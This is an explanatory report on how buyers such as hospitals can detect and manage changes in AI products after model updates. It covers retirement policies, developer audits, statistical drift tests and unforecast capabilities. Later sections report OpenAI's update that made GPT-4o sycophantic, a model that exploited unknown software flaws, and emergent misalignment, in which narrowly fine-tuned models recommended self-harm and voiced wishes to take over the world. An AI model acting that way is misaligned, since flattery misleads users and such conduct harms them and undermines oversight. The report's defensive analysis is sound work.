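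Microsoft also lets some customers choose when to move. They can upgrade when a new default version appears, wait until the old one retires, or refuse automatic upgrades, in which case the product stops working on the retirement date. When Microsoft retired two versions of GPT-4o on 31 March 2026, it moved customers on its standard regional service to GPT-5.1. That service had not offered GPT-5.1 before the upgrade, so customers could have tested it beforehand only on a different service.

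A vendor that has trained its own copy of a model has a harder problem. OpenAI shuts down trained copies along with the original model, and from 6 January 2027 even existing customers will not be able to start new training jobs on its self-serve platform. A vendor that had trained GPT-4.1 on sample discharge letters would lose that copy eight days later and could not train a replacement on that platform.

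The hospital gets only the part of the developer's notice period that the vendor doesn't use. Suppose the vendor gets 60 days' notice and takes half of them to adjust its instructions to the new model. The hospital then has a month to run its test letters, have doctors mark the summaries and get any faults fixed. It could manage that with a test set ready, but probably not if it had to build one first.

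### Cost, bargaining power and security fixes

Every retest costs money. Chishti and colleagues accept that retesting adds computing costs and complexity, and a hospital would also have to pay for doctors' time. Supporters of retesting can reply that a buyer needs to test fully only where an unnoticed failure could hurt someone, and that a vendor can run common tests once for all its customers. If model versions last 12 to 18 months, forced model changes also happen about as often as the annual reviews many buyers already carry out, although optional upgrades and edited instructions add further changes.

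Vendors will have to do much of the work of moving a product to a new model even if buyers do not require change control. *When the Model Retires* (2026) cites earlier research in which Java programmers largely ignored warnings that a software component was going out of use. A vendor cannot ignore such warnings for long when the model runs on the developer's servers, because requests to it fail after the retirement date. Change control mostly adds the work of testing the change properly and showing the buyer the results.

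Bargaining power is a harder problem. Microsoft does not extend retirement dates for anyone, and a single hospital could not have stopped Anthropic from cutting its notice period by two-thirds. Anthropic also has a real reason to retire models, since by its account the cost and complexity of serving them grow roughly in line with the number it keeps available.

Supporters can answer that a buyer mostly has to bargain with its vendor, which can easily pin a version and forward a notice. A vendor that needs more time may be able to buy dedicated capacity from OpenAI after a shutdown. It could also run a model with public weights for as long as it liked, probably with some loss of quality. Abraham and Bucknall describe how the hosting company Replicate labels each deployment with a content hash, a code computed from the files themselves, so a customer can later check that it is using the version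 it tested. These options are realistic for a vendor with some technical staff, but they give the hospital no power over a vendor that refuses.

Security teams usually urge people to install updates quickly, and a buyer that delays a new model version may also delay a fix. A newer model might, for instance, be better at resisting instructions hidden in a document. Developers can partly address this by updating the safety classifiers around a pinned model. The contract can also include an emergency route, under which the vendor installs an urgent fix immediately, tells the buyer the same day and tests afterwards. This would work, but the buyer would have to accept some untested changes. If a stricter classifier began to block letters about overdoses, for example, staff on the ward would be the first to discover the problem.

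### The case for assessing the developer

Even a hospital that tested every version of a model could not see how the developer trained it, what the developer's internal tests found or how well the safeguards hold up under attack. People who favour direct assessment think these facts largely determine whether a model is safe to build on. The vendor does not have this information either, so they want independent auditors and regulators to examine the developer itself.

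Those who want developers assessed directly have some evidence that developers' own documents are a poor substitute. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' published policies for managing catastrophic risks against 65 criteria adapted from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18% and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34%. Most companies scored close to zero on commitments to look for risks nobody had yet identified, and seven scored zero on involving internal auditors. The paper assessed written commitments, and a company may do more or less than it writes down. It also measured a young industry against practices that other industries took decades to develop. But outsiders cannot tell which companies do more than they write down, a problem that auditors would address.

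Published test results leave a similar gap. Seven of the nine developers Abraham and Bucknall studied published safety measurements, but none gave outsiders a way to confirm that the model answering their requests was the one in the report. OpenAI's safety report for GPT-5 used general names for the models, while customers could call a dated version that the report did not mention. A hospital with that report on file might still not know whether it described the model writing its summaries.

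Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, recommend a "trust but verify" approach, with third-party evaluations and legal protection for the evaluators. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, set out the most detailed plan, in which independent experts would use confidential information to check developers' safety and security claims. The experts would examine how developers make decisions as well as the models they sell. The audits would cover misuse, unintended behaviour, information security and social harms such as addiction to AI. Thousands of buyers could then rely on one investigation instead of each attempting their own. Some contributors work for organisations that test AI models, such as METR and Apollo Research, so they have a professional interest in the idea as well as experience of the work.

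The plan has four levels of assurance. A first-level audit takes a few weeks to a few months, might cost $300,000 to $600,000, and relies heavily on what the company tells the auditors. It can find dangerous abilities that show up in standard tests but not those that take skill to draw out. A second-level audit takes months, might cost $1 million or more, and includes a check that customers get the same systems the auditors examined. Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level for all frontier developers now and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced. In January 2026 they thought the top two levels, which are meant to catch serious deception, were not technically or organisationally feasible.

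### How long an audit stays valid

Brundage and colleagues accept that an audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. They would attach conditions to each conclusion, specifying the model version, the safety configuration and how customers access the model. If a condition stopped holding, the certificate would lapse or drop to a lower level until the auditors had reviewed the change. A hospital could compare those conditions with its own set-up, which it cannot do with a certificate that names only a company.

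How often auditors check something would depend on how fast it changes. They would examine governance, safety culture and the company's response to incidents once or twice a year. Each training run, further training of an existing model, new release or serious incident would trigger a separate review. Automated systems would continuously monitor the model's behaviour, configuration and use for changes. The developer would tell the auditors about planned changes, although Brundage and colleagues warn auditors against overreacting to each one.

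The plan does not settle how large a change must be to count as material. Financial auditors have working thresholds for material errors, but Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has agreed on an equivalent for changes in a model's abilities. Abraham and Bucknall's graded triggers are one attempt to provide one, but they also leave the numbers unspecified. Direct assessment therefore has the same problem as change control, and better-qualified assessors do not solve it.

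### What European law makes developers disclose

The European Union already requires some information to pass down the supply chain. Under Article 53 of the AI Act, the developer of a general-purpose model must prepare and update documentation for firms that intend to build the model into their own products. The documentation must give those firms a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limits. The Act as adopted in 2024 applied this duty from 2 August 2025, with an extra two years for models already on the market, and allowed the European Commission to fine developers from 2 August 2026.

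The hospital's vendor would benefit from this article because the vendor builds the model into a product. The hospital only uses the finished tool, so the article gives it no right to the documentation, and it would have to get a copy by contract.

Developers can sign a code of practice to show that they comply. According to Abraham and Bucknall, the code adds measures on documenting models, monitoring them and reporting updates. Under the code, developers of models posing systemic risk also supply their safety frameworks to the EU's AI Office, according to Stelling and colleagues. This fits the case for direct assessment, since a regulator can examine a developer's safety arrangements in ways a software vendor cannot. California's SB 53 instead requires large developers to publish their frameworks, with fines of up to $1 million each time they violate their own.

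The European rules are weakest on updates. Abraham and Bucknall find that the Act and the code often refer to "material" or "substantial" changes without clearly defining when a developer must disclose a change or test again. The Commission has suggested a threshold based on computing power, but this applies mainly to further training. Editing a system prompt involves no training, so a developer could change the summaries that way without coming near the threshold.

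### Few auditors, limited access and no knowledge of the ward

There may not be enough auditors. Brundage and colleagues say that few people have the technical expertise, and that many of them own shares in the companies they would examine. They suggest barring lead auditors from holding such shares directly, letting recent employees work on narrow technical questions, and combining large professional firms with specialist testers. These measures would let the available experts cover more audits, but training new ones will take time, and the most capable models need the scarcest skills.

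Access depends on the developer's consent unless a law requires it. Six of the nine developers Abraham and Bucknall studied had terms that forbade benchmarking or restricted competing uses in ways that could discourage it. Companies also have legitimate secrets, which Brundage and colleagues would protect as companies do in mergers, with secure rooms, monitored devices and small teams under confidentiality agreements. If a developer refused access without good reason, the auditors would assume the worst about whatever it withheld. That threat only works if customers, insurers or regulators insist on an audit, and so far few do. Abraham and Bucknall suggest legal protection for good-faith testing in the public interest, which would help outside researchers but not give them access to a developer's internal records.

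An auditor of the developer also does not know how the buyer uses the model. An auditor who spends three weeks checking whether a model can help with cyberattacks does not learn whether it drops blood thinners from discharge summaries. Brundage and colleagues largely concede this and want separate assessments of how systems behave in particular high-risk settings, though they maintain that an audit of a downstream company is fully credible only if someone has also audited the underlying model. Their concession means direct assessment can supplement the hospital's own checks but not replace them.

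The plan may also miss the model the hospital uses. It applies to models with secret weights that are no more than a year behind the best available. A vendor that pinned a version for 18 months, as a careful buyer might want, could be running a model too old to count as frontier. Auditors would still examine the developer's general practices, but they might no longer test that version.

### Where the three views part

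Whether buyers need change control or direct assessment of developers depends largely on whether they can detect harmful changes themselves. If a hospital can reliably find a harmful update by testing a few hundred letters, it can protect itself even when the vendor doesn't disclose the update, and extended vendor questions that require test results may be enough. If small tests miss most harmful changes, the hospital has to rely on pinning the model version, on notice of updates, and on somebody with better access to check that the notices are complete. Chishti and colleagues found that identical prompts could pass in one run and fail in the next, so tests for harmful changes need to account for variation between runs.

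The views also differ on undiscovered abilities and misuse. A vendor can describe its procedures for both in a questionnaire, but a regression test covers only the cases that somebody thought to include. The case for direct assessment is strongest here because auditors can test a model with its safeguards removed and ask what the developer has already found. But auditors may not know what to look for, and they will not see how a particular hospital's employees use the tool.

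Change control would take much less work if the vendor and the hospital agreed in advance on the kinds of update they expected and on acceptance criteria, meaning the results a changed product must reach before release. An update within those limits could go ahead without a new assessment, while any other update would require one. This is plausible for an edited instruction or a new list of drugs, but less so for a new foundation model, which may differ from the old one in ways that neither side thought to list. Medical regulators have put the idea into practice with predetermined change control plans, so their experience offers some evidence of its limits.

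## Whether a buyer can detect and measure behaviour changes after an update

The evidence is mixed on whether a buyer can find a harmful change by testing. Outsiders can show quite cheaply that a model has changed, but developers with far more staff and data than a hospital have released harmful changes and learned of them mostly from users.

### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

In the best-known measurement, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) gave the same questions to the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4, both now obsolete. The table shows some of their results.

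| What GPT-4 did | March 2023 | June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly judged whether a number was prime | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| Wrote code that ran exactly as delivered | 52.0% | 10.0% |
| Answered US medical licensing questions correctly | 86.6% | 82.4% |
| Answered multi-step questions correctly by searching Wikipedia | 1.2% | 37.8% |
| Gave an opinion when a survey asked for one | 97.6% | 22.1% |
| Answered sensitive questions it was supposed to refuse | 21.0% | 5.0% |

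Some of the largest changes came from how the model followed instructions. The researchers told the model to reason step by step about each number. The March version did so, in answers averaging 638 characters, while the June version mostly replied with just yes or no. The code results fell because the June version put formatting marks around its code. Once the researchers removed the marks, the share of programs that passed their tests rose from 52% to 70%. A programmer reading the code would probably have preferred the June version, but any software that ran the output directly would have stopped working.

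In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected that the paper comparing GPT-4's March and June versions had measured a change in behaviour, not a loss of ability. A model gets its abilities from a long and expensive first stage of training, which developers do not repeat for an update. Cheaper further training then affects whether the model uses an ability in response to a given prompt. The paper's first version, which they were criticising, used only prime numbers in its 500-number prime test and did not check whether the models' code was correct. When Narayanan and Kapoor tried 500 composite (non-prime) numbers, the March version nearly always guessed "prime" and the June version "composite". On their reading, neither version was really doing the arithmetic, and accuracy appeared to collapse because the model's usual guess had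 changed and the test contained only primes.

Chen and colleagues then revised the paper. The figures in the table come from the revision, which uses equal numbers of primes and composites and still finds a large fall. Both results may be right, because the two tests used different composites. Narayanan and Kapoor left out those with any factor below 30. Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random, so most had a small factor, and the March version could correctly classify easy cases such as 16,450. Zou also cautioned, in Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, that it is very difficult to say in general whether GPT-4 or its predecessor was getting better or worse.

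Narayanan and Kapoor accept that the distinction matters less to a buyer than to a researcher, because a product can fail in the same way whether the model has lost an ability or only stopped showing it. If a new model could still list every medicine but no longer did so under the vendor's old instructions, the family doctor would still get an incomplete summary. The distinction does affect the remedy. If the model still has the ability, the vendor may be able to fix the summaries by rewording its instructions. If not, the vendor has to go back to the old version or find another model.

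The medical licensing result is closest to the hospital's problem. Accuracy fell by only about four points, but 12.2% of the answers changed. The June version corrected some old mistakes and made new ones. A hospital that looked only at average accuracy would underestimate how many of its letters the product now handled differently.

Both versions had dated names, so the comparison does not show that any model changed without warning. There is less evidence about models that change while keeping the same name. *ChatLog* (2023), which tracked ChatGPT month by month, found that its score on a reading test fell from 58% to 48% between March and April 2023. The scores moved in steps, with a stable period between them, as one would expect if OpenAI was releasing updates. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes how Kirgis and colleagues tested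 ChatGPT-5 twice through the same alias, two months apart, and found that the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

### Changes that developers' own tests missed

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then used in ChatGPT. The update made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone. One of them trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers.

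Before the release, OpenAI ran automated tests, had expert staff try the model, and gave it to a small group of users. The automated test results were generally good and the users seemed to like the model. Some of the experts felt its behaviour was slightly off, but no test measured sycophancy, and OpenAI released the update based on the users' reaction. By Sunday 27 April, user feedback and OpenAI's own monitoring had made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the old version on Monday, which took about a day. The fault had lasted four or five days. OpenAI had expected the update to be subtle, so it had not announced it proactively, and its release notes included too little detail about what had changed.

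A buyer could easily make the same mistake. If the hospital judged a new version by asking doctors which summaries they preferred, it might accept one whose summaries were more readable but left more out.

Anthropic's faults of August and September 2025 lasted longer, and they arose in the systems that serve its models, not in the models. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*, some requests went to the wrong servers, some outputs contained odd characters or broken code, and the system chose lower-quality responses too often. Willison (2025), in *Anthropic status*, quotes the company's notices, which date one fault in Claude Sonnet 4 from 5 August to 4 September. A second fault, which also affected Claude Haiku 3.5, ran from 26 August to 5 September.

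Users complained before Anthropic understood the cause. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that the decline first looked like normal variation, and the company has admitted that it took too long to notice the faults. Testing the models before release would not have helped, because the faults appeared in a service that customers were already using. Anthropic also needed time to work out which models were affected. It added Claude Opus 3 to the list in its public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), on 12 September, a week after the fault had ended in the other models.

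A case from 2026 is closer to the hospital's situation, because the faults were in a product built on the models. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes that made its programming assistant worse that spring. On 4 March the company lowered the default amount of reasoning the model did before answering, to cut delays, and it reversed this on 7 April after users objected. On 26 March it released a change meant to clear old reasoning once from sessions that had been idle for an hour. A bug made the software clear the reasoning again at every later turn, so the model seemed forgetful until Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April.

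The third change closely resembles an engineer shortening the summariser's length limit. On 16 April, Anthropic added a line to the system prompt telling the model to keep its final responses to 100 words unless a task needed more detail. It had found no loss of quality in several weeks of internal testing. Staff later removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a wider set of tests, and one test showed a 3% drop. Anthropic removed the line on 20 April.

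The bug in the second change had passed human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software test and use by Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic had begun looking into complaints in early March, but at first it could not tell them from the usual variation in feedback, and its internal tests did not reproduce the problems. The three changes affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a vague general decline. Anthropic gives much of the credit for the fixes to users who sent specific examples that its engineers could reproduce. A hospital could therefore ask doctors to attach the letter and the summary to every complaint.

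Developers found and chose to publish all of these cases, which occurred in products with very large numbers of users. A tool used on a few wards would produce far fewer complaints. Programmers also usually notice when code fails, whereas a family doctor who receives a summary that omits the blood thinner may have no way of knowing.

### Testing whether a service still runs the same model

A buyer can test whether a service's outputs have changed without seeing inside it. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) treats this as a standard statistical problem of whether two samples of text differ by more than chance would explain if the same process had produced both.

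The tester picks about 25 prompts and collects roughly ten answers to each as a reference sample. These answers can come from a copy the tester runs if the model's weights are public, and otherwise have to come from the same service on an earlier date. The tester later sends the same prompts to the service with the same settings and collects a second sample of the same size.

The next step is to measure how alike the answers are. For two answers $y$ and $y'$ to the same prompt, Gao and colleagues count the positions at which both have the same token (a word or part of a word):

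$$k(y,y') = \sum_i \mathbf{1}\{y_i = y'_i\}.$$

They average this count over pairs of answers from the reference sample $P$, over pairs from the new sample $Q$, and over mixed pairs, and combine the averages:

$$D = \mathbb{E}_{P,P}[k] + \mathbb{E}_{Q,Q}[k] - 2\,\mathbb{E}_{P,Q}[k].$$

If the service has not changed, mixed pairs are about as alike as pairs from a single sample, and $D$ is close to zero. If it has changed, answers tend to be more like others from their own sample, and $D$ rises. To check whether $D$ is too large to be due to chance, the tester can shuffle the answers between the two samples and recalculate $D$, perhaps a thousand times. If the original $D$ is higher than 95% of the shuffled values, the tester concludes that the service has changed, accepting a 5% risk of a false alarm.

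Gao and colleagues first tried the test on models they had altered themselves. They had rounded some models' weights more coarsely to cut computing costs, and watermarked others by adding a hidden statistical pattern that marks their text as machine-made. With ten answers per prompt, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4%, though it was much weaker against the mildest rounding. It also detected further training more than half the time after only 42 training steps, even when the training data was computer code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia. Buyers may therefore not have to guess which task an update will affect.

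The researchers then tested 31 commercial services that offered four of Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. They compared each service with Meta's published weights, and 11 failed. No audit cost more than a dollar. Some services were further from Meta's weights than a different model would have been. At the time, only two of the nine companies disclosed using techniques that can alter outputs. One of the researchers co-founded Together AI, which passed every test, but the researchers disclosed this link in the paper and have published their code and data.

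A failed test shows that the outputs differ but not that they are worse. On programming problems, where Gao and colleagues could check answers automatically, their distance measure explained about 39% of the variation in accuracy differences.

The hospital could test the finished product by submitting 25 invented letters ten times each. Nobody would have to mark the 250 summaries, so the test would cost very little. It would detect edits to instructions, filters and drug lists as well as new models, provided the edits changed the wording of the summaries enough. A test of the developer's service alone would have missed the Claude Code faults, which did not affect that service. The vendor would have to allow the repeated requests and make sure the product did not return a stored copy of its first answer. A weekly test with a 1% false alarm rate would still have about a 40% chance of at least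 one false alarm in a year, so the hospital should repeat a failed test before blaming the vendor.

Newer work combines this test with fingerprinting, in which a tester asks chosen questions and compares the answers with those of known models. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) used both methods on shadow APIs, unofficial services that claim to resell access to leading models. The methods broadly agreed. For example, both indicated that the models one service sold as GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini did not match OpenAI's own. According to the paper, a pass should not be treated as a certificate, since the test covers only the prompts the tester used.

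One organisation could run such tests on the main developers' services every day and publish the results, so that every vendor learned of an unannounced change at once. Brundage and colleagues propose similar automated monitoring for auditors. But public tests would not cover a vendor's own instructions or filters, and a developer that recognised the test prompts could treat them differently.

Cryptographic proofs are in principle more reliable than sampling, because the company proves for each answer that it ran the promised model. But the company has to cooperate, and the method has been far too slow. Gao and colleagues cite a 2022 system that took 41 minutes to prove one prediction by a small image-recognition model.

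### How many letters the hospital would need

Once the hospital knows that the summaries have changed, it still has to find out whether they are worse. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* points out that none of the earlier drift studies it reviews states its resolution, the smallest change it could have detected. A buyer with marked test cases can work out the resolution from the number of cases.

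Suppose the vendor changes the model every six weeks. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, so this is fast for a single developer, but less so for a vendor that also edits its own instructions to the model. The vendor would make eight or nine changes between annual reviews. If the first change, in week six, made the summaries worse, they could stay worse for 46 weeks before the next review.

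Suppose also that doctors judged 95% of the old version's summaries acceptable, and that the true figure for the new version is 92%. The hospital wants an 80% chance of detecting the fall and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm if nothing has changed. If it tests each version on a separate random sample of letters, the number of letters per version is

$$n = \frac{(z_{\alpha/2} + z_{\beta})^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2} = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,(0.0475 + 0.0736)}{0.03^2} \approx 1{,}060.$$

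Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two acceptance rates, 1.96 corresponds to the 5% false alarm rate in a two-sided test, and 0.84 to the 80% chance of detection. Because the difference is squared in the denominator, a fall half as large needs roughly four times as many letters. With 200 letters per version, the hospital would miss the fall to 92% about three times in four. It could reliably detect only a fall to about 87% or lower.

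The hospital can do better by giving both versions the same letters. With separate samples, one version may get more of the difficult letters by chance, and the formula has to allow for that. With the same letters, the hospital can ignore all those on which the doctors' verdict stays the same and look only at the ones where it changes. If $d$ is the share of letters whose verdict changes in either direction and $\delta$ is the net fall in the acceptance rate, the number needed is

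$$n = \frac{\left(z_{\alpha/2}\sqrt{d} + z_{\beta}\sqrt{d - \delta^2}\right)^2}{\delta^2}.$$

If the verdicts on the two versions were unrelated, they would differ on about 12% of letters, and the hospital would again need around 1,060 letters. But the two versions usually do well on the same letters. If the new version spoiled 4% of the summaries and repaired 1%, $d$ would be 5% and about 430 letters would be enough.

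The GPT-4 medical licensing results suggest that testing both versions on the same questions can realistically reduce the number needed. Detecting a fall in accuracy from 86.6% to 82.4% takes about 1,160 questions per version if each version gets different questions. Because at most 12.2% of the answers switched between right and wrong, about 540 shared questions would have been enough.

Randomness in the model's answers reduces this saving. When Chen and colleagues asked one version of GPT-3.5 the same opinion questions twice, 2.8% of the answers changed, and for a later version 7.0% did. Such changes raise $d$ even without an update. A fixed set of letters can also become outdated as the hospital's patients change, and a vendor that knows the letters may adjust its product to them. The hospital should therefore keep some letters private and replace a few each year.

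Repeated testing also makes a false alarm more likely. If nine independent tests each have a 5% false alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm is $1 - 0.95^9$, or about 37%. To bring the yearly risk back to 5%, the hospital would need a stricter threshold for each test and, if it uses separate samples, about 1,760 letters per version.

For rare but serious failures, such as leaving out a blood thinner, the hospital needs to know the new version's own failure rate more than how it compares with the old one. If a product fails on a share $p$ of letters, its chance of getting through $n$ letters without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. To rule out a failure rate above 1 in 1,000 with 95% confidence, the hospital needs

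$$(1 - 0.001)^n \le 0.05, \qquad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.999} \approx 3{,}000$$

letters with no failure at all. Reusing old letters does not reduce this number. If one summary fails, the hospital needs about 4,700 letters to support the same conclusion. The test is also hard on good products. One that fails only once in 2,000 letters, half the permitted rate, would get through 3,000 of them without a failure only about 22% of the time.

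A buyer may be unable to detect faults that affect a small share of requests. At their worst, Anthropic's routing errors in 2025 affected 16% of requests to one model. If a fault on that scale cut the acceptance rate for affected letters from 95% to 75%, the overall rate would fall by $0.16 \times 20 = 3.2$ points, which a test of about 1,000 letters would probably detect. If the same fault affected 1% of requests, the overall rate would fall by 0.2 points, and the hospital would need about 190,000 letters per version to detect it.

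### What the hospital can catch, and what it costs

The main requirement is doctors' time. The table's figures are based on an assumed three minutes for a doctor to compare a summary with its letter, and they exclude the work of marking the version the hospital first bought.

| What the hospital wants to detect | Summaries per update | Doctors' time per update | Doctors' time for nine updates |
|---|---|---|---|
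| Any marked change in the wording of summaries | 250 | None | None |
| A fall from 95% to 87%, separate letters | 200 | 10 hours | 90 hours |
| A fall from 95% to 92%, same letters, 5% of verdicts changing | 430 | 22 hours | 190 hours |
| A fall from 95% to 92%, separate letters | 1,060 | 53 hours | 480 hours |
| A serious failure rate above 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 150 hours | 1,350 hours |
| A fall of 0.2 points, separate letters | 190,000 | 9,500 hours | Impractical |

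A hospital can afford to detect large falls in quality, and most changes in wording, without the vendor's help. For an important product, it can also afford to detect a three-point fall if it reuses its letters. It could run the cheap wording test every week and have doctors mark summaries only when that test detects a change or the vendor announces one. The wording test will miss some updates, so notice from the vendor is useful even to a hospital that tests regularly.

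Checking for rare failures by hand is too expensive for most buyers. A hospital that sends 500 discharge letters a week would have to mark every letter it sent between one update and the next. But a program can do much of this work if the failure is easy to define. It could compare the medicines in each letter with those in the summary and pass only the mismatches to a doctor. If 2% of 3,000 summaries had a mismatch, the doctor would need three hours instead of 150. The program would need testing, since it might not recognise a brand name or an abbreviation, and it could not detect a misleading account of the patient's illness. A second AI model could mark summaries for such faults, but the hospital would have to keep that model's version fixed too and have doctors check a sample of its marks.

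Buyers can also share the work of testing. A vendor with fifty hospital customers could organise one 3,000-letter test for each update. Even if doctors marked every summary, each hospital would contribute only three hours of their time. The result would apply to the average mix of letters across the fifty hospitals, so a hospital with an unusual ward would still need some tests of its own.

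## Whether an assessment can cover capabilities nobody had tested for

A hospital that marks 3,000 summaries will learn a good deal about how its product summarises letters, but not whether the underlying model can also break into a computer network, because none of the letters required it to try.

Vendor assessments start from a declared use. The buyer writes down what the product is for, rates the harm that doing that job badly could cause, and tests the product on that job. This works for payroll software, which can do only what its programmers wrote. The letter summariser is a foundation model given instructions by the vendor, and its abilities come from training on an enormous range of text and code. The instructions narrow what the model usually does but don't remove any of its abilities. A different request may bring out abilities that nobody at the hospital had considered. The vendor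 may also switch to a successor with new abilities while the declared use on file stays the same.

The hospital can't test for every ability, so it would help greatly if developers could forecast new ones before a release and warn their customers.

### Forecasting new abilities

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not. They concluded that nobody could predict such abilities simply by extrapolating from smaller models. On some tests, including tests of multi-step reasoning, models did no better than chance up to a certain size and much better beyond it.

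Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in 2023 that the jumps might come from how researchers scored the answers, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts. Many tests give credit only for a completely correct answer. If an answer takes $L$ steps and a model gets each one right with probability $p$, independently of the others, then

$$P(\text{all correct}) = p^L.$$

For a 30-step answer, raising $p$, the chance of getting each step right, from 90% to 95% and then to 99% increases the chance of a perfect answer from 4% to 21% and then to 74%. Anyone who counted only perfect answers would see a sudden new ability. They could perhaps have predicted it by tracking accuracy on single steps, which improved steadily.

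In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du and colleagues object that some continuous measures don't capture the ability in question. One is the Brier score, which penalises the gap between a model's probabilities and the right answer, so lower is better. On questions with four options, a model that always puts all its confidence in the first option scores about 1.5 on average. A model that gives each option 25% scores 0.75, half as much, although it knows no more about the questions. They also find that some abilities still appear abruptly under continuous measures, once a model's average error at predicting text falls below a certain level.

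Lu and colleagues, quoted in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), instead attribute the apparent new abilities to a combination of memory, knowledge of language and the capacity to pick up a task from examples in the prompt. If they are right, a user could bring out an unfamiliar ability in a model the hospital already has, without any update.

A buyer doesn't need to settle most of this dispute. An attacker who needs 30 steps to get into a network gains little from completing 29, so the all-or-nothing score reflects the danger better, whatever its faults as a scientific measure. Schaeffer and colleagues offer a better way to predict scores on existing tests, but their smooth curves can't help with an ability nobody has written a test for. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still describes new abilities as difficult to predict from smaller models.

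Forecasters have struggled to predict even the AI abilities they watch closely. In November 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, estimated that AI hacking capabilities were doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model*, two newer models, including Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, then substantially exceeded even the faster estimate, and it was unclear whether they marked a new trend or a single jump.

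### Claude Mythos Preview

*Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a general-purpose language model that found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April 2026 but did not put it on general sale. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave a few major technology companies access so that they could find and fix flaws in their own software first. Anthropic says it did not train the model specifically to do this, and that the skill followed from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy.

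Some people suspected that Mythos Preview's hacking abilities had been exaggerated, so the research group Epoch AI collected the public evidence. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen hacking benchmarks into one index and puts Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Someone who had extended the trend line would have expected Mythos Preview's level of ability in about November, not April.

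The jump was clearest in turning known weaknesses into working attacks. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* likewise reports significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks. The model completed one such attack in 3 of 10 attempts, and no other model had completed it.

Finding flaws was one of the two skills for which Anthropic had held Mythos Preview back, but it is less clear how much better the model was at this. At 21 notable organisations, the number of publicly recorded serious vulnerabilities was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Project Glasswing came with up to $100 million in usage credits, so the companies may have found more because they searched more. The model found one minor flaw in curl, heavily audited software for transferring data. Epoch AI also points out that no public benchmark for finding flaws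 in source code was still hard enough to separate the best models.

Some early comparisons used an internal checkpoint that shared the name Mythos Preview but was much weaker than the model Anthropic gave to its partners. An assessor who filed test results under the model's name alone could have confused the two versions in the same way.

Suppose the hospital's vendor was using another Anthropic model that spring. The announcement would not have changed the hospital's file on the summariser, which was reasonable because the vendor could not buy the new model. But entries in the files on other suppliers were going out of date. A records company might have been keeping its promise to install critical security patches within 30 days, but Epoch AI expects that wide access to such a model would force companies to patch much faster. Many suppliers also report a yearly penetration test, in which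 specialists try to break into their systems. Palo Alto Networks, one of Anthropic's partners, said that frontier models had done the equivalent of a year of such testing in under three weeks.

So an accurate answer can become inadequate because a company the buyer has never dealt with trained a better model. The restricted release gave defenders some time, though perhaps not much. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, interprets a June warning from the Five Eyes cybersecurity agencies (the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) to mean that they no longer think anyone can confine such abilities to well-meaning users.

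An existing vendor framework could respond to capabilities nobody had tested for if someone had the job of following the news. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the policy institute IAPS, points to an earlier sign, a notable jump in capability with Claude Opus 4.6 in February. A hospital that noticed the release of either Opus 4.6 or Mythos could have asked its most important suppliers to shorten their patching deadlines without waiting for the annual review.

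### How narrow training can change behaviour broadly

A fairly small amount of further training can also change a model in ways the vendor did not intend. Betley and colleagues found the clearest example by accident when they trained GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer that contained security flaws. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, where misalignment means behaviour that conflicts with what a model's developers and users want. Models in such experiments have given answers that recommended self-harm and expressed a desire to take over the world.

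*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reproduces the result and extends it to incorrect answers in eight fields, including health, law and personal finance, again with 6,000 requests in each. Every set of incorrect answers caused significant misalignment. Subtle errors caused slightly more misalignment than obvious ones, so a vendor that only skims its training data could miss the more harmful errors.

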